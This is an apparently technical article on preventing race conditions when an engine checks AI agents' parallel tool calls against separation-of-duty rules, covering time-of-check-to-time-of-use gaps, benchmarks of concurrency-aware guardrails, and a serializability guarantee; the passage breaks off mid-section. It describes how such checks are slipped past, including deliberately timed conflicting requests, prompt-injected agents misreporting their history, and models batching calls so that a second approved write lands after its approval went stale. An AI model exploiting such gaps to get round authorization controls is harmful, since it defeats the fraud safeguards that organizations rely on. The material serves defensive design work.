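# Preventing race conditions when agents' parallel actions are checked against separation-of-duty rules

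## Background: rules that depend on past actions, and agents that act in parallel

Separation of duty is a principle of internal control in which an organization splits sensitive work into steps and gives the steps to different people, so that nobody can commit fraud or push through a serious mistake alone. The practice comes from bookkeeping and is far older than computers. In the usual example, one clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a second clerk issues the cheque. Sandhu pointed out in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (1990) that stealing money would require all three to act together.

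Companies now give some of this work to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which software tools to run and in what order. An agent that handles supplier invoices may be able to both edit a supplier's bank account number and approve a payment. Each request by an agent to run a tool is a *call*, and the lasting change it makes is its *effect*. Software placed between the agent and its tools can refuse a call that would let the same agent perform both duties. To do this, the software needs information about what the agent has already done, but if the agent makes several calls at once, that information can go out of date before the software acts on it. Preventing this is a problem of concurrency control, the branch of computing that deals with programs sharing data while they run at the same time.

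### Static rules and history rules

The simplest separation-of-duty rule is static and limits which roles one person may hold. For example, nobody who edits vendor records may also hold the role of payment approver. An administrator can check this when assigning roles, and the result doesn't depend on what people do later.

Static rules are crude, though. In a small office, the same clerk may reasonably prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, as long as the clerk never does both for the same voucher. A rule that allows this has to depend on who has already done what on each voucher. Sandhu calls this dynamic separation of duties and shows why offices need it. A supervisor often stands in for a clerk at lunchtime, which is harmless unless the supervisor then approves a voucher he prepared himself. Clark and Wilson, whose work on commercial data integrity shaped the debate, thought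 dynamic separation was very hard to achieve and should be optional at most, but Sandhu disagreed.

Role-based access control, the standard way of attaching permissions to jobs, covers fewer rules about past actions than its terms suggest. The ANSI standard defines a static and a "dynamic" form of separation of duty. The static form assumes that the system fully controls which roles each user receives, as Chadwick, Xu and colleagues note in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*. The dynamic form limits only the roles that a user may have active together, so it does not catch a conflict with an action from an earlier session. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr go further in *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties*, arguing that the standard model cannot express a dynamic separation rule tied to a particular object.

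The rules that matter for the invoice agent are object-bound. A *duty-conflict rule* forbids one principal from performing two named actions on the same case. The *principal* is the identity to which an action is attributed under the rules. The *history* is whatever record of past actions is used to check such a rule.

### Two early models

Two models from the late 1980s put the history inside the rule. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, formalized in 1989 a code of practice for financial analysts, who must not advise a company while holding inside information about its competitor. A new analyst may open any file. Each choice then closes off the competitors of the company chosen:

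```
Analyst with no past accesses asks for Oil Company-A:  granted
Same analyst then asks for Oil Company-B:              refused
```

Bank-A remains accessible to the analyst throughout, because banks and oil companies do not compete. If the analyst had started with Oil Company-B, the rule would have blocked access to Oil Company-A instead.

The model keeps a matrix $N$ with a row for every user and a column for every file, and $N(u,c)$ is true once user $u$ has had access to file $c$. Write $x_c$ for the group of competitors to which a file belongs and $y_c$ for the company it concerns. The system grants $u$ a new file $r$ if and only if, for every $c$ with $N(u,c)$ true,

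$$x_c \neq x_r \quad \text{or} \quad y_c = y_r.$$

The system then sets $N(u,r)$ to true. The model treats granting the access and updating the matrix as a single change of state, and the central proof relies on this. To show that no analyst can ever hold files on two competitors, Brewer and Nash assume that the system granted one of the two accesses first, and that $N$ already showed it when the second request came up. But a program reads the matrix and writes to it at different moments, so its builder has to ensure that this assumption holds.

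The other model keeps the history on the object instead of in a central matrix. Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, attached to each object an expression that lists the permitted steps and the role allowed to take each one. As people carry out the steps, their names replace the roles, and the plan gradually becomes a record:

```
New voucher:      prepare • clerk;  approve • supervisor;  issue • clerk
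After two steps:  prepare • Tom;    approve • Dick;        issue • clerk
```

All the names must differ. Tom is a clerk, but if he tries to issue this cheque the system refuses.

A voucher goes through perhaps a dozen steps, so its record can hold all of them. An account may collect hundreds of debits and credits, too many to keep on its record, so Sandhu stores only the steps that do not repeat, such as who opened the account. This is enough to support a rule across two objects, such as that Dick should not approve cheques drawn on an account he created. The invoice agent needs a similar rule because the bank details are on the vendor's record and the approval is on a payment, so an engine that checks only the payment cannot detect the conflict.

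### The parts of an authorization system

Most current designs divide the work among a few components with standard names. The *policy enforcement point* intercepts the action and holds it until an answer arrives. The *policy decision point*, or decision engine, applies the rules. The *policy information point* supplies facts that the request does not contain, including the history. (An administration point, where people write the rules, plays no part in an individual decision.)

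*A Scalable History-based Policy Engine*, by Gama, Ribeiro and Ferreira, describes a system of this kind called Heimdall. One of its sample rules bars a user from approving a payment on an invoice if the history contains an earlier "Pay invoice" event with the same user and invoice number. When someone tries to approve a payment, the enforcement point sends a description of the operation to Heimdall, which translates it into a standard event. The decision engine fetches the relevant past events from the information point and evaluates the rule. If any rule concerns the current event, Heimdall stores that event for future evaluations. It then returns "authorize" or "deny" to the enforcement point. The *check-to-record gap* is the time between reading the history for a decision and writing that decision into it.

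The engine needs the history because the correct answer to a request can depend on earlier actions. The request "payables approves a payment to vendor 311" should be allowed if payables has touched nothing, but denied if payables changed the vendor's account number an hour earlier. An engine that sees only the request must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this dependence. The engine computes $D_P(c_t)$, either allow or deny, from a context $c_t = (a_t, o_t, H_t)$ made up of the proposed call, evidence about the current state of the system, and the history. Because the function is deterministic, two calls that arrive with the same $H_t$ each get the answer they would have got alone.

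The history also has to come from a source the agent cannot write to. Otherwise, a model manipulated by a malicious document could falsely report that it had taken no conflicting actions. LeanGuard therefore treats the call itself as untrusted data and takes its facts from a snapshot of the real database and from its own journal. An engine reads the history from the *decision log*, a durable record of requests, decisions and outcomes.

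Logs grow over time, but deleting events from them is risky. Heimdall can discard a pair of "pay" and "approve" events once the payment has gone through, because they no longer matter for the separation rule. Gama and colleagues show how this would break a second rule that caps a user's approvals at 50,000 euros a month, because the deleted approvals still count toward the monthly total. Heimdall detects the conflict and blocks the deletion until an administrator resolves it.

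### Where parallel calls come from

A basic agent loop has no concurrency. The control program around the model, usually called the harness, gives the model the task and the results so far. The model returns one tool call, the harness runs the tool, and the loop repeats. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe agents this way in *Sapien*, and the description fits many agents.

Many model interfaces let one response contain several tool calls. The model writes all of them before it sees any results, and the harness may run them in parallel to save time. If the first call is refused, the second has already been written and may already be running.

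An agent can also act in parallel by splitting a job into pieces and starting a sub-agent for each. Each sub-agent has its own loop and conversation, and one sub-agent's calls don't appear in another's conversation unless the harness passes them on. But sub-agents commonly share an account and credentials, so from the outside they look like a single party doing several things at once.

Retries are easier to overlook because nobody intended the calls to run in parallel. The harness sends a call, receives no reply before its time limit, and sends the call again. The first call may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished with only its reply lost. If the harness instead stops waiting and moves on to a different action, that action can overlap with the first call in the same way.

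### History rules written for agents

Three systems published in 2026 apply these older ideas to agents, but they differ considerably in how much they specify about overlapping calls.

Sapien, from a group mostly at Google, uses a language model to turn the user's request into a policy before a task begins. The policy is a regular expression over tool calls. Under `read_inbox . send_email`, for example, the agent may send an email only after reading the inbox. A choice such as `change_bank_details + approve_payment` would allow either call but not both, which is a simple separation-of-duty rule. But each policy governs a single task, so a bank change on Monday would not block a payment in a new task on Friday.

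Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent and asking whether any permitted sequence of calls reaches the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a set of short tasks, and 62–85% on the longer tasks of Toolathlon. Both the evaluation and the interface treat calls as a sequence. A function called `can_advance` checks a proposed call without changing the engine's state, and `advance` records the call once the tool has returned, so the gap between check and record lasts at least as long as the tool takes to run. Tiffany and colleagues do not say what happens if the harness checks a second call during that gap. They say that a "shuffle" operator can constrain concurrent agents, but it specifies which interleavings of steps are acceptable, not how the engine should handle two checks at once.

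LeanGuard's policies, written in the proof language Lean 4, can check whether something happened at the previous relevant event, whether it ever happened, or whether a condition has held since some earlier event. Each check can cover the events of one principal, one conversation or one resource. The policies can easily express a duty-conflict rule, such as one that denies an approval if the same principal has ever changed the vendor's bank details. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms, agents executed at least 33 calls that LeanGuard's policies forbid when they ran without it, and none when they ran with it.

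The runtime described by Sankar and colleagues writes a *dispatch reservation* into its history before a tool runs, so later decisions take account of calls still in flight. If a call's outcome stays unknown, the runtime keeps the reservation and does not retry the call automatically. In the policies for a second benchmark, one rule bars any new call while an earlier one is unresolved. Writing the reservation first removes the tool's running time from the gap between checking a call and recording it. A shorter interval remains between taking the snapshot and writing the reservation, and Sankar and colleagues do not state how the runtime orders two calls that are both inside it. The soundness theorem does not settle this, because it guarantees only that an allowed call satisfies the policy for the history the engine was given, and the engine could have been given the same history for both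 calls.

The third system, described in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), uses "separation of duties" in a narrower sense. It places a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor between the agent and the operating system, so that the party proposing an action is never the party approving it. The gate issues approvals that work only once, so their validity depends on past use, but it does not check who has done what on a case. An early version stopped only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval; the corrected version stopped them all.

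Jing also found that simultaneous writes lose log records without any error message, 9.66% of them with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Using a file lock and a single write forced to disk reduced the loss to zero, but the delay per write was about four and a half times as long. Such losses are serious for a duty-conflict rule because a missing record looks the same as an action that never happened. Jing tested only writes, and the paper does not cover races between two decisions.

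### The example: vendor 311

Suppose a company runs an accounts-payable agent under the principal "payables". The agent has started two sub-agents, A and B. A duty-conflict rule forbids any principal from both changing vendor 311's bank details and approving a payment to vendor 311, because a party able to do both could redirect the vendor's money to itself. The history is empty. A requests the change of bank details, and at about the same time B requests approval of a payment.

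The rule attributes calls by A and B to payables, even though A and B are different agents. If it counted sub-agents separately, payables could escape it at any time by starting another one. Brewer and Nash addressed the same problem in 1989. They applied their rule to the user, never to a pair of user and process, because otherwise an analyst could open both oil companies' files by using two programs. Separation also depends on the parties being independent. For steps that programs decide, Sandhu wanted the separation to move to the people behind the programs, with no single programmer able to modify all of them. A and B answer to the same operator and take instructions from the same main agent, so whatever misleads that agent can mislead both. The log should still record which sub-agent made each call, to help anyone who investigates later.

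The engine enforces the rule correctly when it handles the calls one at a time. If A's call comes first, the engine allows and records it, then finds it in the history when B's call arrives and refuses the payment. If B's call comes first, the engine allows the payment and refuses the change of bank details. But if the engine reads the empty history for both calls before it has recorded either, it allows both.

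## How two conflicting calls both pass

Suppose the engine takes 40 milliseconds to read the history, apply the rule and write its decision to the log. Sub-agent A asks to change vendor 311's bank details, and 15 milliseconds later sub-agent B asks to approve a payment to the same vendor.

| Time | A: change bank details | B: approve payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Engine reads the history: empty | |
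| 15 ms | | Engine reads the history: empty |
| 40 ms | Engine writes "allow" as log entry 1 | |
| 55 ms | | Engine writes "allow" as log entry 2 |
| 70 ms | Tool changes the account number | |
| 90 ms | | Tool marks the payment as approved |

The engine applied the rule correctly both times, because the log still had no record of A's call at 15 milliseconds. But by 90 milliseconds, payables had changed the account number and approved a payment to it.

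Security researchers call this fault a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old answer. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the classic Unix example, in which a privileged program checks a file's permissions and an attacker swaps the file for a link to a different one before the program opens it. The vendor 311 race needs no attacker, because A's and B's calls each make the other's check out of date. But *Fast Distributed Evaluation of Stateful Attribute-Based Access Control Policies* (Bui, Stoller and Sharma) describes a user who causes such a race on purpose by sending conflicting requests to two servers at once.

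### Why the application sees no clash

A's tool writes to vendor 311's row in the vendors table, and B's tool writes to a row in the payments table. A database that makes writers of the same row take turns delays neither call. A version number on the vendor's row doesn't help, since approving a payment leaves that row unchanged. The two calls conflict only through the history. Database researchers call the general pattern write skew.

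Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give a similar example with money. A team has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits, and two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. One transfer debits Alice's account and the other debits Bob's, so the writes don't overlap. Either transfer alone is within the limit, but together they bring the team's spending to 11 credits. Peng and Wu call this failure *stale authorization*, which means acting on an "allow" after the history behind it has changed.

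Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested how well common safeguards work when the relevant fact is in another table. Their test bed, ShiftGuard, changes a PostgreSQL database while an agent's action is pending. In one case, the agent is about to delete an unused file when another program adds a reference to it in a separate table. A version check on the file's own row, a check on a global change counter, and a condition on the row's contents all allowed the deletion.

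They then added a condition to the deletion statement so that it would delete the file only if the reference table held no reference to it. This worked when the other program had already committed its reference. When the two operations overlapped, the statement still deleted the file in all 100 trials, because the database could evaluate the condition on a snapshot from before the reference was committed. An engine that checks for a conflicting payment in the same statement that changes the bank details could fail in the same way.

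The software that runs an agent's tools can miss the conflict too. The runtime in *Agentao* (2026) checks permissions, then runs the permitted calls as a batch. Calls to the same tool instance run one at a time, but independent tools may run in parallel. Changing bank details and approving payments would normally be separate tools, so a runtime built this way could run A and B at the same time.

### Four gaps and their traces in the log

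The check-to-record gap is one of four delays that can let an action through on out-of-date grounds. They need different repairs, so an investigator has to find out which one was at fault. A list of allowed actions with times isn't enough for this. Each entry should also show when the engine read the history and the last entry it saw:

```
entry  action                history read       recorded   effect
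1      change bank details    0 ms, up to 0      40 ms      70 ms
2      approve payment       15 ms, up to 0      55 ms      90 ms
```

The engine checked entry 2 against a history that ended at entry 0, although entry 1 comes before entry 2 in the log. It read that history at 15 milliseconds and did not record entry 1 until 40 milliseconds, so the two decisions overlapped. Without the "history read" column, this would look like an error in the rule, because the engine allowed a payment 15 milliseconds after logging a conflicting change.

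A tool acts some time after the engine logs an "allow" for its call. If the engine counts a call against later ones as soon as it records the call, this delay alone can't let the forbidden pair through. If it counts only completed actions, as Sapien does, the gap between checking a call and recording it includes the tool's running time.

Other facts can still change before the tool acts. Zheng and colleagues had a program ask a separate authorization service for permission and then write to the database. Whenever they revoked the permission between those two steps, the write still went through. In a log, the revocation would appear between the decision and the effect. An "allow" with no effect points to a different problem, such as a crash. Such an "allow" can leave payables barred from approving payments because of a bank change that never happened.

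Two conflicting calls can both pass when one of them waits for human approval after its check. Suppose the engine checks B's payment at 9:00, finds no conflict and asks a manager to approve it. Payables changes the bank details at 9:10, the manager approves the payment at 9:30, and the engine releases it relying on the 9:00 check. Peng and Wu call this a stale approval. The log shows a conflicting entry between the check and the release, and no second read of the history after the manager's answer.

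*Between a write and its appearance on a replica.* Large systems often keep copies of a database and read from whichever is convenient. As Bui and colleagues note, the copies can return slightly out-of-date data. Suppose B's call arrives at 300 milliseconds, long after the engine recorded entry 1, but the engine reads a copy that has not yet received that entry:

```
entry  action                history read       recorded   effect
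1      change bank details    0 ms, up to 0      40 ms      70 ms
2      approve payment      300 ms, up to 0     340 ms     375 ms
```

These decisions did not overlap, so a faster engine would not have prevented the error. The sign of a lagging copy is a history read that started after entry 1 was in the log but did not return it. If the two times come from different machines, the clocks may differ by more than the gap between those times. The entry numbers still show that the engine missed entry 1, but not whether overlap or a lagging copy was the cause.

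### The odds of an overlap

Let each call's check-to-record gap last $w$, and let the engine read the history for the two calls at times $a$ and $b$. If the later reading comes at least $w$ after the earlier one, the first decision is already in the log and the engine refuses the second call. Both calls therefore pass exactly when

$$|a-b| < w.$$

Suppose first that both calls start at random moments within the same period $T$. Drawn as a point in a square of side $T$, the two start times are at least $w$ apart in two corner triangles, which together have an area of $(T-w)^2$. The chance that both calls pass is therefore

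$$1-\left(1-\frac{w}{T}\right)^2.$$

With $T$ = 200 ms and $w$ = 40 ms, this is $1-0.8^2$, or 36%.

If conflicting requests arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, the chance that at least one starts during a given call's gap of $w$ seconds is $1-e^{-\lambda w}$. At two requests a second and a gap of 40 milliseconds, this is $1-e^{-0.08}$, or about 8%. This figure excludes requests that started up to 40 milliseconds before the call, which also overlap with it. Including them raises the chance of an overlap to about 15%.

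The length of the gap matters a great deal. The table applies the same formula to three gaps. The middle one, 1.77 seconds, is the average time that Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured between an agent's check and the tool call that relied on it. The longest is a half-hour wait for human approval, assuming that the engine reads the history before the wait and doesn't reread it afterwards.

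| Gap | Two conflicting requests per second | One conflicting request per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 8% | 0.001% |
| 1.77 s | 97% | 0.05% |
| 30 min | almost 100% | 39% |

The small top figure in the right-hand column assumes that the requests arrive independently. That column may look more realistic, because two conflicting requests a second for a single vendor would be very unusual, but calls that a model writes in a single response don't arrive independently, because the harness may send them almost together. If both start within the same 50 milliseconds, the first formula gives a 96% chance that both pass. If they start less than 40 milliseconds apart, both are certain to pass.

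Measurements by Zheng and colleagues show how easily an ordinary load test can miss a short gap between a check and a write. They ran up to 16 background writers, each making 20 changes a second. With 16 writers and a pause of 0.3 seconds before an unchecked write, as many as 66% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. When the program instead checked the database immediately before writing, the figure never rose above 0.2%. They then forced the change into the brief interval between that check and the write, and 45.5% of all trials ended in an unsafe write, including every trial in which the change made the action unsafe. The check had only made unsafe writes rare under ordinary load, and somebody who can choose when to send requests can still cause them deliberately.

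### Tests with shared budgets and stock

Peng and Wu's paper presents MasuGate, a system that ties policy decisions to the state they depend on, and compares it with unprotected checks. In its first large test, 256 transfers compete for one team budget that has room for 50. Over five runs, a plain check followed by a write let through an average of 79.4 transfers. Cedar, a policy engine that received the amount already spent as part of each request, let through an average of 80.8. Two versions of MasuGate, a single global lock, and a hand-written database transaction each let through exactly 50.

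The unprotected checks still refused about 175 of the 256 transfers, because later checks took the first transfers into account once those reached the budget record. The checks would therefore have appeared to work for most of the run. A team that overspends by a few transfers may be able to absorb the loss, but a single overlapping pair of calls is enough to break a duty-conflict rule, because it gives one principal both duties.

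The second test imitates a purchasing department. Each of 256 scripted workflows chooses an item, checks the agent's daily cost, the team's budget and the stock, waits, and then places the order. The wait is 50 milliseconds to simulate reasoning, or one second for the 20% of workflows that need human approval. Peng and Wu directed half the work at a busy team and a scarce item so that conflicts would be common. The busiest user could afford two more workflows that day, and the busiest team could afford one more order.

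Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with two products for governing agents, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent. The counts below are averages over five runs, except in the last column, which gives the worst result from the five runs.

| System | Workflows committed | Valid | Stale authorizations | Users / teams / items over their limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 12.6 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
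| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 41.4 | 8 / 8 / 1 |
| MasuGate (either version) | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Microsoft's toolkit kept every user within the daily cost limit but overspent a team's budget and oversold an item in every run. Its cost counter, CostGuard, checks the remaining allowance and deducts the new charge in one indivisible operation before the wait begins, so two workflows can't both claim the same ten cents. CostGuard doesn't track team budgets or stock. The toolkit's policy engine checked those against figures in the database, which the workflow updated only after the wait. Any number of other workflows could pass the same check in the meantime.

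Omnigent also has a built-in cost rule, but it only reads what a user has spent so far and returns a verdict. The workflow added its cost later, with the order, so the cost limit failed too. If a governance product is said to "track state," a buyer should ask which state it updates in the same step as the check. For vendor 311, that state would have to include the record of which duties payables has already performed.

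The tests used no language model, so they don't show how often real agents issue conflicting calls. The percentages reflect the amount of contention that Peng and Wu chose, and there is no reason to expect the same figures elsewhere. MasuGate's developers designed the tests and configured the rival products themselves, and they acknowledge that the safety of such products depends on how a company connects them to its database. The rules tested concerned budgets and stock, not duties, but the mechanism should carry over to duty-conflict rules because A and B, like the two transfers from Alice's and Bob's accounts, are each acceptable alone and write to different places.

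### Tests with language models

Lilienthal and Hong published the first study of TOCTOU races in language-model agents. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, uses 66 tasks from AgentDojo that each need at least two tool calls. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and found 56 tasks in which a later call relies on data that an earlier call read and that could change between the two calls.

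Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, mainly with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the plans the agent produced. The third defence combined a check and the action that relied on it into one tool, so that no model step came between them. Together, the three defences cut the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, and the average gap between check and action from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. They do not explain why so few runs counted as vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans did.

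The labels mark where a race could have happened, whether or not one did. The tasks also involve one agent making calls in sequence, which is easier to handle than two sub-agents acting at once. The shorter gap makes an overlap less likely but still possible. With two conflicting requests a second, the chance would fall from 97% to about 15%.

Jiang and colleagues extended this work to ten open-source agents that operate a web browser. They tested the agents on five real websites and on pages they built to change while the agent is deciding what to do. Every agent failed on at least one type of change. Agents that select page elements by name instead of by screen position often coped when an advertisement moved a button, but they failed when the button stayed in place and the facts behind it changed. For example, an agent with a limit of $600 saw a ticket at $500 and bought it after the price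 had risen to $700. This failure is closer to the vendor 311 case, where the payment looks the same before and after the bank change. The researchers' defence watches the page and cancels the action if anything has changed, which shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. They accept that software outside the website can't close it completely.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the vendor 311 case. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, worked on a ticket system in which each approval was valid only for a particular version of a ticket. All five put two approved writes to the same ticket into a single message. Both approvals were for version 7, so the first write made the second approval invalid. LangChain, a framework for building agents, applied the second write anyway in all five runs. The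 models caused the problem by grouping their calls, without any outside interference.

In that experiment, a fresh check just before the second write was enough to stop it. That would not be enough for A and B, because the engine made a fresh check for B and the log was still empty. The experiment still shows that current models readily generate a second action before they know what the first has changed.

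### Documented incidents

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on the security of the systems in which agents run. Only two, by Lilienthal and Hong and by Jiang and colleagues, study TOCTOU races. Rashidi also describes a published flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a TOCTOU race. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust prompt. In that case, one action ran before its own check, rather than two actions each making the other's check out of date. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 fixed product advisories on approvals, and in five of them something changed between the approval and the action.

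Neither author lists a case in which two conflicting duties passed a check together, and none of the agent experiments used a duty-conflict rule. This is weak evidence that such cases don't occur, because the race produces no error message and both of its log entries are ordinary "allow" decisions. To find one, a company would have to search the log for any principal that has both changed a vendor's bank details and approved a payment to that vendor. If the rule has been in force throughout, the search should find nothing.

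## Stating the guarantee and working out which calls must be kept apart

A search of the log finds forbidden pairs only after they have gone through. Anyone building or judging an engine also needs a way to define which runs are correct when calls overlap. Database researchers have long used serializability for this. A group of concurrent requests is *serializable* if its result matches that of running the requests one at a time in some order. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) explain in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* that if each transaction keeps the data correct when it runs alone, a serializable mixture of them does too. Someone writing a rule can therefore think about one call at a time.

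The "result" has to include what was read as well as the final contents of the database. *CoAgent* (2026), which covers agents sharing a code repository or a computing cluster, also requires each agent to have read what it would have read at its place in the order. In an authorization engine, the reads that matter are the ones it uses to make its decisions.

### Policy-state serializability

Peng and Wu adapt the idea to rule-checked calls under the name *policy-state serializability*. The policy state is the set of facts that the rules may consult. For vendor 311, it is the history of duties performed for that vendor. A run satisfies the condition if there is a one-at-a-time order of its finished calls in which:

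1. any call that finished before another began also comes before it;
2. each "allow" or "deny" is the answer that the rules give immediately before that call's place in the order;
3. every allowed call has its effect at its place;
4. no denied call has an effect; and
5. the effects and the final policy state are the same as in the actual run.

A call that is waiting for human approval has no place in the order until it ends in a final "allow" or "deny".

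Two equations express the same thing. Let $S_i$ be the policy state just before call $i$, and let $Q_i$ be a trusted, read-only function that extracts the facts the rule needs from that state. The policy $P_i$ then gives the decision

$$d_i = P_i(req_i,\, Q_i(S_i, req_i)),$$

and the effect $E_i$ determines the next state:

$$S_{i+1} = \begin{cases} E_i(S_i, req_i) & \text{if } d_i = \text{allow} \\ S_i & \text{if } d_i = \text{deny.} \end{cases}$$

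Vendor 311 starts with an empty history, and the two calls can run in only two orders. In either order, the engine allows the first call and refuses the second, so no serial order produces two "allow" decisions. An engine that refused both calls would also violate the guarantee. It would block the forbidden pair, but the first call in either order is checked against an empty history and should be allowed.

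The timing condition matters when the engine reads a lagging copy. Suppose the company had written a weaker, one-way rule, under which a principal that has changed a vendor's bank details may not *afterwards* approve a payment to that vendor. The bank change finishes at 70 milliseconds. At 300 milliseconds the engine checks the payment against a copy that lacks the change, and allows it. Without the timing condition, this run would satisfy the guarantee, because the calls could be ordered with the payment first, which the one-way rule permits. The timing condition rules out that order because the bank change had finished before the payment request arrived. If the two calls had overlapped, that order would have been legitimate and the guarantee would have allowed both. The actual rule for vendor 311 forbids the pair in either order, so reordering the calls cannot justify allowing both.

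Policy-state serializability covers only facts that the rules read. It doesn't cover the agent's reasons for making a call, and the rest of the database may run under weaker guarantees. In *When AI Agents Commit*, He and Yu (2026) propose a stricter condition called Cognitive Serializability. It requires a moment when everything the agent used in its reasoning is still unchanged, including database rows, retrieved documents, the policy and the authority behind the request. Suppose payables asks to change an account number because of a supplier's letter, and the supplier then withdraws the letter. The change fails Cognitive Serializability, but it passes Peng and Wu's policy-state serializability unless some rule reads the letter's status. In 28 test histories, He and Yu's prototype prevented every anomaly they injected and added 3.22 milliseconds to the average commit. A duty-conflict rule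 depends only on recorded actions, so policy-state serializability is enough for it.

### The theorem and its conditions

Twenty overlapping calls have more than $10^{18}$ possible orders, too many to enforce the condition by trying them all. Peng and Wu prove that a suitable order always exists if the engine keeps certain calls apart. Their theorem relies on *conflict keys*, which they call logical scopes. Each key is a name for a part of the history that two requests must not use at the same time.

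For call $i$, let $R_i^P$ be the keys for the facts that its rules read, and let $R_i^E$ and $W_i^E$ be the keys for the facts that its effect reads and writes. Calls $i$ and $j$ conflict through the policy when

$$W_i^E \cap R_j^P \neq \varnothing,$$

which can happen even if they write to different tables. The keys $K_i$ that the developers declare for the call must cover everything:

$$R_i^P \cup R_i^E \cup W_i^E \subseteq K_i.$$

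The engine must also protect any key that two calls share. It can run the calls one at a time, reserve the relevant state in advance, or check before committing that nothing under the key has changed. If the policies are also bounded programs with properly typed inputs, every run satisfies policy-state serializability.

The proof places each allowed call at the moment its effect commits, and each denied call at the moment the engine records the denial. These moments fall between the call's start and end, so the order respects real time. Any other call that could change a fact the decision depends on shares a key with this one, so the engine has either held that call back or detected the change. The engine therefore used the facts that hold at the call's place in the order.

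A single omitted key breaks this argument. Suppose the team that maintains vendor records declares only `vendor-row:311` for a bank change, while the payments team correctly declares `duty:payables:311` for an approval. The two calls share no key, so both can pass. MasuGate rejects an action that lacks a required key declaration, but it cannot detect that a declaration is incomplete.

The theorem also assumes that every change to the policy state goes through the engine. If an administrator's script uses payables' credentials to write a new account number directly into the vendors table, the history has no entry for it. The engine will then let payables approve a payment, even if it orders its own calls correctly. Peng and Wu exclude direct database writes, administrative scripts and alternative tools from the guarantee unless they are synchronized through the same declarations.

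*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves a similar result for a system that refuses forbidden pairs of actions within a session. The proof requires that the list of forbidden pairs be complete and that the enforcement point check the actions of concurrent sub-agents one at a time. When Muruaga deleted one pair from the list, the success rate in a benchmark of 544 data-stealing attacks rose from zero to 39.9%. A missing key would be harder to notice than a missing rule, because the rule would still work whenever calls arrived separately.

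### Rules about absence and rules about presence

Keeping calls apart takes time, and some rules don't need it. The duty-conflict rule for vendor 311 lets payables approve a payment only if payables has *not* changed the bank details. Other rules require that something has already happened, for example that someone else has approved the invoice.

Suppose entries are only ever added to the history, and the engine reads an old version $H'$ when the current one is $H$, so $H' \subseteq H$. If an absence rule gives "deny" on $H'$, the engine has found a conflicting entry, which must still be in $H$, so the denial is right. If the rule gives "allow", it may be wrong, because $H$ may contain a conflicting entry that is missing from $H'$. With a presence rule, the risk is reversed. An approval found in $H'$ is also in $H$, so "allow" is right, but "deny" may be wrong because the approval may have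 been added after $H'$.

Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain the general principle with two tasks that computers often share over a network. One is detecting deadlock, in which programs wait for each other in a circle. A machine that finds such a circle can report it at once, because further information about who is waiting for whom will not make it disappear. The other task is deleting unused objects from memory. A machine that sees no reference to an object can't safely delete it, since another machine may hold one. A program is *monotonic* if more input never takes away from its output:

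$$S \subseteq T \implies P(S) \subseteq P(T).$$

According to the CALM theorem, a program has a consistent distributed implementation that needs no coordination if and only if it is monotonic. As the history grows, a presence rule allows more requests and an absence rule allows fewer.

Presence rules lose this advantage if somebody can withdraw an approval, because the rule then also requires the absence of a withdrawal. Recording the withdrawal as a new log entry doesn't help. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) discusses a set stored as two lists, one of additions and one of deletions. Both lists only grow, but the set of items still present can shrink. Approvals that expire cause the same difficulty. So do single-use approvals, like those in Jing's system, because the engine has to establish that nobody has used them yet.

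A wrong denial still delays a legitimate payment, and it also violates policy-state serializability if the approval had finished before the payment request arrived. But a retry can correct the denial, and no forbidden pair goes through in the meantime. A company might accept some wrong denials so that it can read approvals from a nearby copy of the log.

### Why the duty-conflict rule cannot avoid coordination

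Bailis and colleagues give an exact test for whether a set of operations needs coordination. An *invariant* is a condition that every valid state must meet, here that the history contains no forbidden pair. Two servers might start from the same valid history and handle calls without consulting each other, each keeping its own history valid, then merge their histories by taking the union. The operations are *invariant confluent* if every such merge gives a valid history. Formally, if $\sqcup$ is the merge, $D_i \sqcup D_j$ must be valid for all states $D_i$ and $D_j$ that valid steps can reach from a common ancestor.

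The two calls on vendor 311 fail the test:

```
Common ancestor:  { }                                            valid
Server 1:         { payables changed 311's bank details }        valid
Server 2:         { payables approved a payment to 311 }         valid
Merged history:   { both entries }                               invalid
```

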